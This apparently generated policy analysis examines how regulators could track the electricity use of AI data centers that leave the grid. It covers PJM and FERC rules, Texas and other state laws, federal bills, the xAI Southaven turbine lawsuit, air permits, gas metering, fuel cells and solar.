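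The orders would also produce a useful record of how much power co-located data centers use. Customers of the new services will pay toward keeping the grid's frequency steady and restarting it after a blackout. Their charges will depend on gross demand, which includes the power a site generates for itself, so PJM will have to learn the full demand even of a data center that reserves 0 MW. A power threshold based on gross demand would work about as well for a co-located site as for one that buys all its power.

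PJM proposed to start the new services in June 2029, and FERC pressed it to explain why they couldn't begin sooner. Under the orders, a power plant owner who doesn't want to name a transmission customer for the data center can instead disconnect the plant from PJM and run the plant and data center as an island. PJM would then have no further record of the site's demand.

### Texas, and bills that favor leaving the grid

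Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects In Texas* notes that SB 6 added requirements for behind-the-meter projects as well as grid connections. A large customer must tell its utility about backup generators that could carry at least half its load, and ERCOT can order it to run them in an emergency. A new large load needs approval from the state's utility commission to connect to a power plant already serving the grid, and the commission can impose conditions after ERCOT studies the effect.

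These requirements don't apply to an islanded site. Thomas suggests that ERCOT's new power to disconnect large customers may have encouraged on-site generation in Texas. If so, a rule tied to grid connections has led some developers to build sites it doesn't cover.

Several US states are making it easier to leave the grid. Ohio's House Bill 15, from 2025, gives behind-the-meter plants a 45-day approval process with no public notice or hearing, though the state still receives an application. New Mexico lets operators of microgrids (small local power networks) bypass its renewable energy requirements. A 2025 New Hampshire law exempts off-grid electricity providers from regulation as public utilities.

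Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act, introduced in January 2026, would exempt new utilities with no connection to the public grid from federal electricity regulation. The GRID Act would go further and keep large new data centers off the grid. Both bills will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

The bills have different aims, but each would increase the number of large sites whose power use no utility measures. Congress could easily fix this by making the exemption conditional on a filing that gives the site's rated capacity, its owner and the company using its chips. Developers would have little reason to refuse, since filing would be a tiny burden compared with waiting years for a grid connection.

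### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's experience shows what a regulator can learn about a site that makes its own power, and how slowly. The company, now part of SpaceX, powered its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, with trailer-mounted gas generators from June 2024. Residents of the nearby Boxtown neighborhood fought the pollution, and in July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

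That month an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, for a plant to power Colossus 2. On July 29 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would need no air permit. It considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay less than 12 months.

The first three turbines arrived on August 1. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in April, there were 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. By June there were 57, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

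As evidence that the plant was not temporary, the NAACP cites the concrete pads under the turbines, transformers, gas lines and exhaust stacks at least as tall as a three-story building. The plaintiffs say the turbines weigh more than 200,000 pounds each, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

EPA's January 2026 rule on new turbines created a category for temporary ones and set emission standards for them. A turbine that stays longer than 24 months loses its temporary status, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026). Turbines in this category are still stationary sources, which undercuts the claim that mounting a turbine on a trailer makes it mobile.

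The rule also exempts portable turbines that qualify as "nonroad engines," which EPA regulates as mobile sources. Trinity Consultants, which corresponded with Mississippi's regulator about the Southaven turbines, explains in *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* that nobody can use this exemption until EPA writes emission standards for such turbines. If EPA does so, portable turbines could avoid the main construction permit for large polluters, as the law firm Clark Hill points out.

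In June the Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to shut off power for AI that supports military operations. The court refused on October 19. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. She held that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted, and that the state's advice to xAI did not bind the court.

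The case continues, and the court has not yet ordered any turbine shut down. Mississippi's permit board has approved 41 permanent turbines for the site. It upheld that permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

The possible penalties are modest for a company that wants power quickly. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year. By Thomas's revenue figures, 495 MW of AI computing earns $5 billion to $6 billion a year.

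### Air permits as a second trigger

A data center that switches from the grid to its own gas turbines may disappear from the utility's records, but it usually appears in the air regulator's. The Clean Air Act requires a construction permit for a new plant that could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year in an area that meets federal air standards, as Southaven's county officially does. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 3.4 tons per megawatt. At that rate, a plant reaches 250 tons at about 73 MW and 100 tons, the threshold for some other air permits, at about 29 MW. Gas turbines like these therefore need air permits at plant sizes in the same range as the power thresholds in New York and Texas.

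The match is a coincidence and doesn't hold with better pollution controls. Only the smaller turbines at Southaven had selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. A developer that cut its plant's emissions by 80 percent could build about 360 MW before reaching 250 tons, so a limit in tons is a poor measure of computing.

The permit files are more useful than the 250-ton limit. Thomas's team used them to identify turbine models and capacities that companies had left out of press releases. Mississippi also requires permits for many plants below the limit, so the state can have a file on a fairly small site. An AI law could require air regulators to forward any application for a generator that serves a data center, and set its own threshold in megawatts.

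However, an air permit describes a power plant, which may be in a different state from the chips, as the Southaven plant is. The plant may also belong to another company. Chevron, for example, is building a gas plant in West Texas for a Microsoft data center, according to Fortune (2026). A regulator would have to ask each plant's owner who buys the power, and then ask the buyer what it uses the chips for.

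A gas plant is also hard to hide from the air. A thermal photograph from October 31, 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines at Southaven running. Such photographs can supplement satellite methods that rely on cooling equipment, which show a site's size but not whether it is operating. One photograph can't show a three-month training run, but a series would give a rough record of when the plant ran.

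The federal government is meanwhile narrowing its air-emissions reporting. In July, EPA (2026) announced that its Acid Rain Program does not apply to islanded power plants. Plants in that program measure their emissions continuously and report their hourly electrical output, and EPA publishes the data. For an islanded AI site, those reports would have been the closest substitute for a utility meter.

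In August EPA proposed letting states decide whether to notify the public about permits for smaller sources, according to TechRadar's *EPA proposal could leave communities guessing about pollution from data centers*. If a state chose not to, its officials would still have the files, but residents and researchers, who did most of the investigating in Southaven, would find them later or not at all.

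### Fuel cells, batteries and solar

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oracle plans to use up to 2.45 GW of them at a Stargate site in New Mexico, partly because residents opposed the turbines in the original plan. Thomas reports that the manufacturer's cells emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than turbines. With that reduction from Southaven's rate, a site could reach roughly 900 MW before it emitted 250 tons. Fuel cells therefore weaken the air trigger more than any other equipment now on order.

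Data centers that generate their own power still need gas. A 100 MW gas plant uses about 20 million cubic feet a day, and fuel cells use only somewhat less. The pipeline operator meters the gas to bill for it, so a regulator who can't see a site's electricity use could ask the operator instead. Pipelines also need permits, and New Mexico has blocked one that would have supplied the Oracle site. A developer with its own wells could avoid the operator's meter, which is possible in West Texas but not in most places.

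Developers add batteries because the load of a training cluster can jump faster than a gas engine can respond. The Memphis site had 324 MW of batteries by May 2025. Batteries smooth out the swings in load during a training run, but they don't generate power or reduce the energy the site needs, so they can't replace a power plant.

A data center running on solar panels and batteries could avoid the utility, the air regulator and the pipeline operator, but it would need a lot of land. Assuming that panels average a quarter of their rated output and need six acres per megawatt, a 100 MW data center would need 400 MW of panels on 2,400 acres, nearly four square miles, and more to get through the winter. Even a 20 MW site would need close to 500 acres. Local officials would have to approve a project of that size, and it would be easy to find in satellite photographs.
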